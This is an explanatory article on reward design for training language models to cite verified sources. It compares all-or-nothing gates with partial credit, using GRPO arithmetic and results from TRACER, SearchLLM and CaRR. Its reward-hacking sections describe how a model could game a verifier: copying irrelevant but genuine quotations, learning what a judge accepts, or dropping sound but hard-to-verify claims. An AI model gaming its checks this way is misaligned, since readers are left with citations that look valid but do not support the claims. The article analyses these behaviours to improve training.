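# Verified provenance as an all-or-nothing reward in reinforcement learning, and how models can game the verifier

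## How models are trained to cite, and what a program can check about a citation

Language models write false claims fluently, and they sometimes cite sources that do not exist. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to reduce both faults by training models to attach evidence to what they write. In recent versions, the model produces a provenance record for each claim, which is a structured entry that names a source, the relevant passage, and how that passage supports the claim. A program called a verifier checks the records, and the result determines the model's reward in training. Some researchers use a hard gate, a rule that gives no reward if any required check fails. Others give partial credit, a reward that rises with the share of checks or claims that pass.

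An early system of this kind was GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions and supports its answers with quotations from web pages. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it on human preferences. Paid raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each quotation supported its claim. A second model learned to predict their judgments, and its score served as the reward. The training also included a few mechanical penalties, such as one for a quotation that did not match its source, but it relied on people to judge support. With an automatic verifier, software also checks support on every attempt, so researchers can change the rule without collecting new ratings.

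### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring its attempts at questions. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, includes the model's searches, the text they returned and the final answer. The model produces several rollouts for each question, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The verifier scores each rollout, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the text of higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the text of lower-scoring ones less probable. This process repeats with more questions.

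Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the two standard cases. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Many setups give a reward of 1 only if every test passes, while some give a reward proportional to the number that pass. Rewards for citations involve the same choice between all-or-nothing and partial credit.

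Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes, so training usually starts with imitation. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on answers with provenance records to teach it the format. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a graded reward for the content of the answer and the accuracy of the records.

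The algorithm they used, and the usual one in this field, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work of 2024. GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same question. The score is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts on one question earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the group mean is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this convention, which divides the sum of squares by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one less than that number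 gives about +1.62 and −0.54, but the logic is the same.

Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.65; if four succeed, each gets exactly +1. Some researchers consider this a flaw, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert points out that this weakens the signal from hard questions where one attempt in many succeeds.

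GRPO also gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose an answer contains five sound citations and one invented one, and a hard gate sets its reward to 0 while other rollouts in the group earn 1. The update then makes the whole answer less probable, including the sound citations. The reward doesn't identify which sentence was at fault, so the model can learn this only from many comparisons between rollouts that differ in different places.

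When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, whether they all failed or all succeeded, the model learns nothing from the question. Each reward equals the group mean, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does, and every rollout's advantage is 0. Many versions of GRPO add a separate penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. This penalty can still change the model slightly, but it contains no information about which answer was better. DAPO, a later refinement of GRPO, discards groups in which every rollout earns the same reward.

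How often this happens depends on how hard the reward is to earn. If each rollout independently has a 25% chance of earning a reward of 1, about one in ten groups of eight rollouts will contain no success. If the chance is 5%, about two in three groups will contain none.

The same arithmetic applies to penalties. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *HERALD* that if every rollout in a group commits a fault, subtracting a fixed penalty from each one lowers the group mean by the same amount and leaves the mean-centred rewards unchanged. The penalty's average squared effect on those rewards is λ²f(1 − f), where λ is the size of the penalty and f is the share of rollouts at fault. This effect is largest when half the rollouts are at fault and zero when none or all are. Group-relative training therefore cannot correct a fault, however large the penalty, unless some rollout in the group avoids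 it.

### Correct, supported, relied on

Suppose a user asks what is written on a motorcycle in a photo. The model calls a tool that reads text in images, the tool returns "Yamaha", and the model answers "Yamaha", citing the tool's output (adapted from *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Three separate things may be true of this answer. It is correct if the lettering does read "Yamaha". The cited source supports it if the tool's output, when accurate, makes the claim true. The model relied on the source if it gave this answer because of what the tool returned.

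Any of these can hold without the others. If the tool misread a blurred "Yanmar", the source supports the answer, but the answer is wrong. If the model cites the output of a different tool that only counted the wheels, the answer is correct, but the cited output doesn't support it. If the model recognised the badge by itself and added the citation afterwards, the answer is correct and supported, but it didn't come from the cited source.

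GopherCite's results show that an answer can be supported without being correct. Raters judged 80% of its best version's answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported. But training to cite did not make its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues say this is because a document can support a claim and still be wrong, or describe a fictional world. They also state that their method does not try to ensure that the quotation is the reason the model made the claim.

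Correctness is the easiest of the three to score during training, because a program can compare the answer with a reference answer. That works only for questions that already have a recorded answer. A citation check needs no reference answer, which is much of its appeal, but it doesn't test whether the answer is correct.

### The checks, from weakest to strongest

A verifier can check six things about the motorcycle answer. To distinguish them, suppose the system stores every tool output it has ever produced under a number, and the answer cites output 417.

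1. Does the record parse? The program confirms that the entry has the right format and that no field is empty. A record full of nonsense can pass.

2. Does the identifier exist? The program looks up number 417 in the files. An invented number fails.

3. Did this rollout retrieve the source? Output 417 might exist and even contain the word "Yamaha", but come from another attempt at the question, so that the model never saw it on this occasion. The program compares the cited number with the log of what this rollout received.

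4. Is the quoted text an exact substring of the source? The letters of "Yamaha" must appear in output 417, in that order and without a break. A record that quotes "Yamaha 1975" fails if the tool returned only "Yamaha".

5. Does the source entail the claim? Entailment means that the passage, if true, makes the claim true. The output "Yamaha" entails that the lettering reads "Yamaha". It does not entail that the motorcycle dates from 1975.

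6. Does removing the source change the answer? The program blanks out output 417, leaves everything else in place, and has the model answer again.

Parsing a record, looking up an identifier, comparing it with a log and searching for a string are exact computations. They take almost no computing time and give the same result every time, provided that the log is complete. Liu and colleagues define the two failures of identifiers so that they cannot overlap. A cited passage is a fake if it is absent from the whole collection, and a real source that the model did not retrieve if it is in the collection but was never returned to the model. They give a third definition to a rollout that answers without searching.

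Designing an exact check still involves choices. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues ignored differences of capitalisation and penalised quotations below a minimum length. Without a minimum, the word "the" would count as a valid quotation from almost any page in English. Models also learn to pass this kind of check fairly easily. After only 60 steps of imitation training, GopherCite copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. To handle the rest, the researchers restricted which words it could produce inside quotation marks.

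Checking entailment requires judgement, which in practice comes from a trained model. This can be a purpose-built classifier or a general language model instructed to judge, and either can be wrong. One of GopherCite's answers shows what the exact checks miss. GopherCite was asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. It correctly answered Castleford and quoted a sentence saying that Castleford is home to the Castleford Tigers. The quotation mentions neither the county nor the river, and the raters marked the answer as unsupported.

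How much judgement it takes to check entailment depends on how the claim uses its source. Wei and colleagues have the model label each link as quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference. For a quotation, the substring check leaves little to judge. For an inference, such as the claim that the motorcycle's maker is a Japanese company, comparing strings is not enough, and the verifier has to decide whether the step is sound and whether the source contains enough to support it. The models they tested were good at quotation and struggled with inference, so the claims that are hardest to verify are also those on which models most need checking. Wei and colleagues avoided the need for a judge in training by comparing the model's records with reference records that experts had checked, which restricts training to questions that have such records.

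To run the removal test, a program deletes the source and reruns the model. It can compare short answers exactly, but longer answers need a judge to decide whether the meaning has changed. The test takes at least one extra generation per source, and the result can be hard to interpret. If the model still answers "Yamaha" without output 417, it may have ignored the tool in the original run, or it may have used the tool then and found the same word on the badge in the photograph during the rerun. If the answer changes, chance variation between runs may be the cause. Yu and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity to removal as a useful filter, not as causal proof.

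The order of the list is therefore only approximate at the top. Entailment concerns whether the source supports the claim, while removal concerns whether the model relied on the source, and neither implies the other. For example, a model can depend entirely on a passage it has misread, so that removing the passage changes the answer even though it never supported the claim. The exact checks establish only that a citation is genuine, and Liu and colleagues likewise note that proving a source was retrieved doesn't prove that it supports the claim.

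### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing the intended task worse or not at all. It can happen when what a program checks differs from what its designers want. Lambert considers models fairly robust to this in mathematics and programming, where passing the check comes close to doing the task. The risk is greater with citations, because the properties that a program can compute exactly are not the ones that a reader cares about.

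If the reward depended only on the exact checks, a model could collect the full reward every time by running one search and copying any sentence from the first result under each of its claims. This behavior could emerge without any planning. Early in training, a few rollouts would attach a genuine but irrelevant quotation by accident. They would score higher than rollouts whose quotations contained a copying error, so the group-relative update would make them more probable, just as it would for a rollout whose quotations supported its claims.

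## The case for withholding the whole reward when one citation fails

A verifier usually gives each answer several scores, such as one for correctness and one for citations, but the training algorithm needs a single number. Adding the scores is the simplest way to combine them, but researchers who favour a hard gate object that a correct answer can then make up for an invented source. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a zero for the invented source makes the whole reward zero, however good the rest of the answer is.

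Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and attaches three provenance records to each answer. Under an additive rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, and the records earn up to another half point, in proportion to the share that pass. Under a multiplicative rule, an answer earns 1 point if it is correct and all its records pass, and 0 otherwise.

| Attempt | Reward (sum) | Advantage (sum) | Reward (product) | Advantage (product) |
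|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 of 3 records valid | 1.50 | +1.09 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Correct, 2 of 3 valid, 1 invented | 1.33 | +0.82 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 3 of 3 valid | 0.50 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 0 of 3 valid | 0 | −1.36 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the sum, the correct answer with an invented source has an advantage of +0.82, so training makes that answer more probable, including the invented source. Under the product, the same answer has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less probable.

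Giving citations more weight in the sum would not fix this. If a full set of valid records earns w points instead of half a point, the answer with the invented source earns 1 + 2w/3. The group mean is 0.5 + 2w/3, so this answer stays half a point above the mean for any w. If w exceeds 1.5, the wrong answer with three valid records also scores above the mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning, describes a case in which a model raised a summed reward while its answers got worse. In response, it recommends keeping the weights unchanged and rewarding secondary qualities only when the main outcome is right.

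The result depends on the other attempts in the group. If the other three had all been correct with valid records, the answer with the invented source would have scored below the mean under either rule. A sum is most likely to reinforce invented sources on questions the model often gets wrong, because a correct answer there is enough to beat the average. The table also shows a drawback of the product, which gives an answer with one bad record the same −0.58 as a wrong answer with three.

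The same reasoning applies to the claims within one answer. If the citation score is an average, an answer with nine well-supported claims and one fabricated claim can still score well. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) therefore sets a minimum score that every claim must reach.

### Evidence from other gated rewards

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, compared adding a set of scores with multiplying them. They trained SearchLLM, a model with about 30 billion parameters that writes search answers for the social media app RedNote. Some scores measure requirements, such as factual grounding and correct format, and they consider an answer unusable if it fails one of these. Other scores measure desirable qualities, such as richness and brevity. They argue that a weighted sum produces a "seesaw effect", in which the model improves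 whatever is easiest, such as length, at the expense of factual consistency.

On the hallucination measure, where higher is better, the starting model scored 0.9176, the model trained on the sum scored 0.9714, and the model trained on the product scored 0.9836. The sum-trained model also beat the starting model on format and basic answer quality, so the final scores don't show it sacrificing any of the three requirements, but it improved less than the product-trained model on two of them. These scores come from the same system that supplied the rewards. However, human experts who compared answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which model wrote them also preferred the product-trained model to the baselines.

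SearchLLM uses a soft gate. Wu and colleagues add a small constant to the requirement scores to avoid exact zeros, then take the geometric mean. If one of three scores is 0 and the other two are perfect, the answer keeps about 21% of its reward. Their comparison therefore supports multiplying the scores over adding them, but it doesn't test withholding the whole reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a strict all-or-nothing reward. A language model compares the whole response with documents retrieved from the web, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. They argue that this resists reward hacking because a model gains nothing from stylistic changes that would slightly raise a graded score. Their reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction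 following, fell by only 1.4%. A graded factuality reward reduced false claims by less and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 22.8%. But the all-or-nothing reward penalised contradictions rather than bad citations, so it would accept a claim that none of the documents mentions, which a check for support would reject.

*H²R* (2026) compares a hard gate, a soft gate and no gate on the extra reward a 7-billion-parameter model could earn for its intermediate reasoning in mathematics. With the hard gate, which gave the extra reward only to correct answers, the model reached 45.65% accuracy, compared with 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong answers with high scores for their reasoning was zero with the hard gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 34.2% with no gate. This is only an analogy for citations, because here correctness is the condition and good reasoning earns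 the bonus. The results fit the argument that a model will learn to collect whatever reward a failed attempt can still earn.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) support the principle in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, but their training result does not. Their example is a chain of reasoning that names Qatar as the host of the 2022 World Cup, gives Qatar's capital as Dubai, and concludes that the answer is Dubai. The last step follows from the one before, but Dubai is not Qatar's capital, and a single quality score can hide the difference between valid logic and factual accuracy. They scored each reasoning step on seven qualities, and a step earned its full score only if its logic and factual support both reached a threshold. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward was no more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

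This reward was weaker than a hard gate in two ways. A failed step still earned the lower of its logic and support scores, and the researchers added the step scores to the reward for a correct final answer, so a correct answer could still make up for unsupported steps. The null result therefore isn't evidence against a true product, but it does show that a gate on only part of a reward may achieve nothing. Zhang and colleagues had more success using a non-compensatory rule to choose among finished answers. On 500 arithmetic questions, the rule chose a correct answer 58.2% of the time, compared with 55.8% for a majority vote.

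Any gate also has to open often enough for the model to learn from it. *What Broke & Why* attributes its gate's success partly to a graded measure of correctness, which let the gate open on a meaningful share of rollouts. For tasks where nearly every rollout fails, it recommends imitation training, partial credit or easier questions first.

### TRACER's reward, step by step

Yu and colleagues apply the multiplicative rule to citations in TRACER, a system that uses tools to answer questions about images. They call its traceability reward a "hard faithfulness gate". Five of them had also worked on GenProve, for which Wei and colleagues instead added a score for the answer's content to one for its provenance.

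GenProve's results show a trade-off between the provenance and content scores. Its provenance F1 combines precision, the share of the model's records that match the reference records, with recall, the share of reference records that the model reproduces. When Wei and colleagues trained the model without the content score, provenance F1 rose from 51.21% to 60.32%, but BLEU, a measure of the answer's word overlap with a reference, fell from 42.22 to 24.60. A reward that is a weighted sum of the two scores makes the model trade one against the other. TRACER gives no reward for either a correct answer or good provenance alone.

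TRACER is based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with about 8 billion parameters that accepts images. It can call seven tools, which describe the image, read text in it, locate an object, describe a region, count objects, search the web and do calculations. Each tool call gets an identifier, such as OCR_1 for a call to the text reader. The model writes its answer one sentence at a time and attaches at least one provenance record to each.

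Each record names a tool call, a piece of its output and one of the three relations that GenProve also uses:

- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats what the tool returned, such as the word "Yamaha".
- **Compression:** the sentence shortens a longer output without adding any reasoning. The tool lists many details of the picture, and the sentence says that it shows a Yamaha motorcycle.
- **Inference:** the sentence combines, compares or calculates from one or more pieces of evidence. One tool identifies the manufacturer and a web search gives the date of its first race, and the sentence says when that manufacturer entered racing.

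In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced these relations for tracing the sentences of a text to their sources, along with a fourth category for everything else, such as negation. They had different annotators relabel a tenth of the examples and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across four groups of texts, kappa ranged from about 0.49 to 0.62 for the choice of relation and from 0.60 to 0.74 for the choice of source sentences. If a gate required the one best label, it could withhold the reward from a sound answer over a distinction on which human annotators often disagree. The evaluation prompt that Yu and colleagues published is more lenient because it checks whether the stated relation is reasonable.

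The verifier first checks the schema of the whole output. The output must be valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and every sentence must have a number and at least one record. The result, C_schema, is 1 or 0.

For each record, the verifier then checks whether the named tool call took place, whether the cited evidence comes from that call, and whether the evidence supports the sentence in the stated way. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the record's validity, v, is the product of the three results.

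The traceability reward multiplies the schema result by the validity of every record in the answer:

R_trace = C_schema × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

It is 1 if everything passes and 0 if anything fails. The total reward also includes R_vqa, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_cite, the share of tool calls that appear in at least one valid record:

R_total = R_vqa × R_trace × (1.0 + 0.5 × R_cite)

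Suppose the question is when the manufacturer of a pictured motorcycle first entered racing. The model describes the image, describes one region of it, reads the text and searches the web. It answers correctly, and its records cite the text reader for the manufacturer and the web search for the date. All the records pass. Two of the four tool calls are cited, so R_cite is 0.5 and the reward is:

1 × 1 × (1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25

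Now suppose the record for the date quotes a sentence the search never returned. The validity of that record is 0, so R_trace and the total reward are also 0. The answer is still correct and the record for the manufacturer is still valid, but neither earns anything. A wrong answer with perfect records would also earn 0, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a false citation.

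R_cite is meant to discourage wasted tool calls. If the model had skipped the two uncited calls, it would have earned 1.5 instead of 1.25. It could also have raised R_cite by adding a valid but unneeded citation for each of those calls.

Because the gate multiplies over every record, it gets stricter as answers get longer. If each record independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with three records passes about 86% of the time, and one with 30 passes about 21%. The answers in TRACER's dataset average 2.57 records, so its results concern short answers.

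Small differences in convention can matter a great deal under this rule. The prompt Yu and colleagues used to create their training records numbers each tool call by its position in the whole sequence, so if the third call is the first web search, it is GoogleSearch_3. Their evaluation prompt numbers each tool's calls separately, which would make the same call GoogleSearch_1. A verifier that applied this second definition strictly would reject a sound record and, with it, the whole answer. The high traceability scores they report suggest that their evaluator did not apply it strictly.

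### Credit for individual tool calls

Under ordinary GRPO, a wasted tool call in a successful rollout gets as much reinforcement as a useful one. Yu and colleagues add a local credit to distinguish them. The credit for a tool call is 1 if the answer is correct, every record passes and at least one record cites that call, and 0 otherwise, so repeated citations of the same call add nothing.

They multiply this credit by 0.3 and add it to the reward for the tokens the model wrote to call the tool. In the successful motorcycle example, the tokens that requested the text reading and the web search get 1.25 + 0.3 = 1.55, while the tokens of the two uncited calls and the answer get 1.25. The algorithm then compares these values with those of the other rollouts in the group.

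A single failed citation removes the local credit as well as the main reward. If the racing date has a false citation, the call to the text reader loses its credit, even though it returned sound evidence that the answer used properly. The credit therefore helps the model learn which calls were useful in a fully successful rollout, but doesn't help it find the fault in a failed one.

*STAMP* (2026) describes the opposite approach for search agents. It credits the step that first found evidence the verifier later confirmed, whether or not the rollout succeeded, because a low-scoring rollout may still contain a good search that the model should not learn to avoid. TRACER's rule is simpler and never rewards any part of an answer with a false citation, but it discards information about which searches were good.

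### TRACE-Bench

Yu and colleagues built the TRACE-Bench dataset to train and test TRACER. They started from *ToolVQA* (2025), a collection of questions about images with a record of the tool calls that lead to each answer. ToolVQA does not specify which tool output supports which part of the answer, so they gave a vision-language model the question, the tool outputs and the correct answer, and had it write a short explanation with a provenance record for every sentence.

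The researchers then filtered the results in three stages, first discarding examples with the wrong conclusion or a malformed record. Next, they applied the removal test to each cited piece of evidence and discarded the record if neither the answer nor its provenance changed. Finally, they used a language model to check that each cited call existed, that the evidence came from it, and that the stated relation made sense.

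Of 23,655 candidates, 14,183 survived, so even when a model was given the correct answer, about 40% of its attempts failed at least one test. However, the removal stage is stricter than anything in TRACER's reward. Yu and colleagues used it only to select data, and the reward during reinforcement learning doesn't test whether an answer depends on the evidence it cites.

About two thirds of the 36,431 records in the dataset are quotations, 23% are inferences and 10.5% are compressions. More than half of the quotations come from image descriptions and text readings, while inferences rely mainly on web searches and calculations. Quotation is the easiest relation to check, so this mix makes verification easier. A dataset with more inferences would depend more on the verifier's judgement.

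### What reinforcement learning added

Yu and colleagues used 10,470 examples for training, 1,163 for validation and 2,550 for the final test. They first trained the model to imitate the dataset's answers and records, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per question. For the reinforcement learning, they chose questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which reduces the number of cases where all eight rollouts earn the same reward.

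The imitation stage also taught the model to pass the gate often before reinforcement learning began. The model then answered 73.56% of test questions correctly, and 77.53% of its answers were traceable, meaning that every record passed. If correctness and traceability were independent, about 57% of its answers would have earned a reward. TRACER's results therefore don't show what a hard gate does when a model rarely passes it.

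Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 73.56% to 78.23% and provenance F1 from 70.70% to 90.52%. Traceability, the share of answers with no failed checks, rose from 77.53% to 93.61%. The model's tool calls on the test set fell from 4,034 to 3,486.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came earlier, from imitation training. With tools, the original Qwen model answered 26.62% of the questions correctly, and imitation training without provenance records raised this to 70.94%. Yu and colleagues report that TRACER beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools by 23.80 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about the gate's effect because TRACER had trained on more than 10,000 examples from the same dataset.

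### What happened without the gate

To separate the effects of the two provenance rewards, Yu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning without R_trace and then without R_cite. All figures except tool calls are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | Traceability | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.56 | 77.53 | 68.42 | 73.15 | 70.70 | 4,034 |
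| Full reward | 78.23 | 93.61 | 89.24 | 91.85 | 90.52 | 3,486 |
| Without R_trace (the gate) | 74.58 | 91.67 | 82.15 | 83.40 | 82.77 | 3,839 |
| Without R_cite | 75.13 | 87.28 | 74.20 | 85.12 | 79.28 | 4,251 |

The full reward gives the best result in every column. Reinforcement learning with it raised traceability by 16 points, but the model trained without the gate still gained about 14 points, reaching 91.67%.

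The definition of R_cite probably explains this, because it counts a tool call only if a valid record cites it. Even without the gate, the verifier still had to check the records, and valid citations still earned more than false ones. In the motorcycle example, the false record for the date would leave only one of the four calls validly cited. R_cite would be 0.25 and the reward 1.125, compared with 1.25 if both records were valid, so the false citation would reduce the reward by a tenth instead of to zero. "Without R_trace" is therefore a form of partial credit, and the experiment compares partial credit alone with partial credit plus a gate.

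When the researchers removed R_cite, the main reward became a pure gate that gave 1 for a correct answer whose records all passed and 0 otherwise. Traceability was lower than in the version without the gate, 87.28% against 91.67%, even though the gate enforces traceability. Precision was also lower, at 74.20%, and the model made more tool calls than the one trained by imitation alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that without R_cite the model explores too much and becomes less selective about which tool outputs it treats as evidence. Each extra citation also gives an answer another chance to fail the gate.

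The gate had a larger effect on how well the model's records matched the reference records. Without it, provenance F1 fell from 90.52% to 82.77%, and precision and recall fell by similar amounts. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the model wrote plausible records that did not match the correct evidence or relation. Yet the judge that measured traceability accepted nearly as many answers without the gate as with it. Either the judge missed some bad records, or the model cited acceptable evidence that differed from the reference. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. This matters for the case for a gate, because only if the judge missed bad records would the results mean that the gate prevented false citations.

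The experiment has other gaps. Yu and colleagues do not report a model trained with reinforcement learning on correctness alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have happened without any provenance reward. They also don't say whether removing R_trace from the main reward removed it from the local credit for tool calls. If it didn't, the version "without the gate" was still trained partly on R_trace. Finally, they give only one result for each version. With 2,550 test questions, the random choice of questions would typically shift a traceability score by only about half a point, but a second training run could differ by more.

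### How far to trust the measurements

The traceability scores come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received each answer with its tool log and judged whether the records passed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can be biased and sensitive to the wording of its instructions. They do not name the verifier that determined the reward during training. If it was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a similar model with similar instructions, part of the increase from 77.53% to 93.61% could come from TRACER learning what that judge accepts.

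Provenance F1, which rose by almost 20 points, provides some protection against this because it compares the model's records with reference records instead of relying on a new judgment. But one language model wrote those references and another judged them during filtering, so an error that language models tend to share could appear in both the training signal and the test.

Yu and colleagues report no test of whether TRACER games its reward. Such a test could include a human review of records that the verifier passed, or a count of citations that add nothing to the answer. Part of the case for the gate is that it leaves a model less to exploit, but their work doesn't test this for citations. The gate prevents a correct answer from making up for a false record, but a model can still earn the full reward with a false record that the verifier accepts.

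The paper also states that a valid record does not prove that the model internally relied on the evidence. Its experiments cover only one 8-billion-parameter model, seven tools and one source of questions, and it leaves larger models to future work. The risks it lists include trusting provenance records too much when the verifier is imperfect, and using them to make misleading explanations look credible. It recommends keeping the original tool logs so that people can audit the records, and advises against high-stakes use without independent verification.

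## The case for partial credit

Researchers who prefer partial credit agree that a verifier should check citations, but they want the reward to reflect how many pass. They object to using a hard gate on longer answers because it seldom gives a reward, scores an answer with one bad citation the same zero as one whose citations are all invented, and gives the model an incentive to leave claims out.

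### How often a long answer passes

Suppose each item that needs support passes its check with probability p, independently of the others. An answer with n items passes every check with probability pⁿ. If the answer is also correct with probability c, and this doesn't depend on the checks, it earns a reward with probability c × pⁿ. The probability that a group of G rollouts earns nothing is then:

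(1 − c × pⁿ)^G

The table applies this to a model whose items pass 90% of the time and whose answers are correct half the time, with eight rollouts per question.

| Items in the answer | All items pass | All pass and the answer is correct | All eight rollouts earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 36% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 17% | 22% |
| 20 | 12% | 6% | 61% |

With 20 items per answer, the model would learn nothing from about three questions in five, even though nine in ten of its citations are sound.

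A pass rate of 90% per record is realistic for a model that has only had imitation training. At that stage, 77.53% of TRACER's answers passed every check. With about 2.6 records per answer, this implies a pass rate of roughly 91% per record. At that rate, an answer with 20 records would pass every check about 14% of the time.

These figures are pessimistic because they assume that faults are independent, when in fact faults tend to cluster. One failed search can spoil several citations in the same answer. In the extreme case, a tenth of the answers contain only bad records and the rest contain none. Then 90% of records still pass, and so do 90% of answers, regardless of their length.

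A gate also ignores differences between failures. Suppose four rollouts answer correctly with 20 records each, of which 19, 17, 12 and 4 are valid. A gate gives all four a reward of 0, so each has an advantage of 0. If the reward is the share of valid records, the advantages are about +1.04, +0.69, −0.17 and −1.55, and training moves the model towards the rollouts with more valid records. But it also makes the best rollout's one invalid record more probable.

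Graded rewards can also train the model on noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small differences between rewards produce advantages as large as big differences do. If four answers are equally good and their scores differ only because the judge made small errors, the model still gets a full-sized update.

### The incentive to say less

Leaving out a claim that passes with probability q multiplies the whole answer's chance of passing by 1/q. Suppose an answer contains nine claims that each pass 95% of the time and one that passes 60% of the time. The answer passes about 38% of the time with all ten claims, 63% without the doubtful one, and 66% if one of the stronger claims is dropped too. Under an all-or-nothing reward, any claim that the correct answer doesn't need lowers the expected reward unless it is certain to pass.

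Leaving out a claim helps the reader when the claim has no support, such as when a model reads "Yamaha" on a motorcycle and guesses the year it was built. But some claims are sound and still hard to verify. A user might want to know whether the maker was already racing when this motorcycle was built, which requires combining several sources. A verifier is more likely to reject that inference than a plain quotation. Since the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts a claim, the model can earn more by replacing inferences with quotations, even if they are less useful.

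How many claims a model can drop depends on what else the reward requires. TRACER must give the correct answer, so it can't drop the claims that the answer needs. It also reproduced more of the reference records after reinforcement learning with the gate than before, so there is no sign that it learned to say less. When the task is a long report with no reference answer, there is no such requirement to limit how much the model leaves out.

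Partial credit can still reward a model for leaving out doubtful claims. If the reward is the share of claims that pass, dropping the doubtful claim in the example raises the expected share from 91.5% to 95%. The incentive is weaker than under an all-or-nothing reward, but a one-sentence answer with a safe quotation can still earn full marks. To penalize omissions, the verifier needs a list of what the answer should cover, fixed before the model writes the answer.

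### CaRR: grading against a fixed list

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use such a list to train search agents, models that answer a question by searching and reading web pages over many steps. Each of their synthetic training questions chains several facts together. Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), measures how much of that chain the agent documents.

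Before training, a language model splits each question into rubrics. Each rubric is a single factual statement with blanks for the people, places or things the agent must find. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a race-winning motorcycle. Its rubrics would state that a certain company made the motorcycle, that a certain person founded the company, and that this person was born in a certain town, which is the answer.

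A judge model then checks the agent's final response in three steps:

1. **Entity identification.** The response must explicitly name whatever fills each blank in the rubric.
2. **Support.** A program gathers the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites. The judge decides whether this text fully supports the completed statement.
3. **Connection.** The supported statement must link to the agent's answer, either directly or through other supported statements that share an entity with it.

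The rubric score is the share of rubrics that pass all three steps. In the example, an agent that fails to support the statement about the race still scores 2/3. If it fails to support the statement about the founder, it scores 1/3, because nothing then connects the company to the town. If it fails to support the birthplace, it scores 0. CaRR therefore gives partial credit, but none when the link next to the answer is missing.

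Without the connection step, the agents learned to find entities that fitted isolated statements but were unrelated to the answer.

C-GRPO, the training method that uses CaRR, combines the rubric score with a reward for correctness:

R = (1 − α) × R_o + α × R_o × R̂_r

R_o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R̂_r is the rollout's rubric score divided by the highest rubric score in its group. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.3. A correct answer earns 1 if it has the best rubric score in its group, 0.85 if it has half that score, and 0.7 if it has no valid support. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer with incomplete evidence can therefore earn the full reward if no other rollout in its group has a higher rubric score.

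This reward is useful when all eight rollouts are correct, because the model would then learn nothing from an outcome-only reward, while C-GRPO still favours the better-documented answers. The reward doesn't help when all eight are wrong.

### What C-GRPO achieved

The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested them on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the agent could use up to 128,000 tokens of context.

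| Model | Imitation only | Outcome-only reward | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 14.1 | 14.7 | 17.5 |
| 30 billion parameters | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |

Outcome-only training made the larger model worse than imitation alone. Agents trained this way made fewer tool calls over time and often settled on an answer after checking only the last few facts in the chain. Agents trained with C-GRPO also made fewer tool calls at first, but later searched more, apparently to document more of the rubrics. The extra searching helped most at higher token limits. At 64,000 tokens, the limit during training, C-GRPO led outcome-only training by only 1.0 point for the smaller model and 1.9 points for the larger one.

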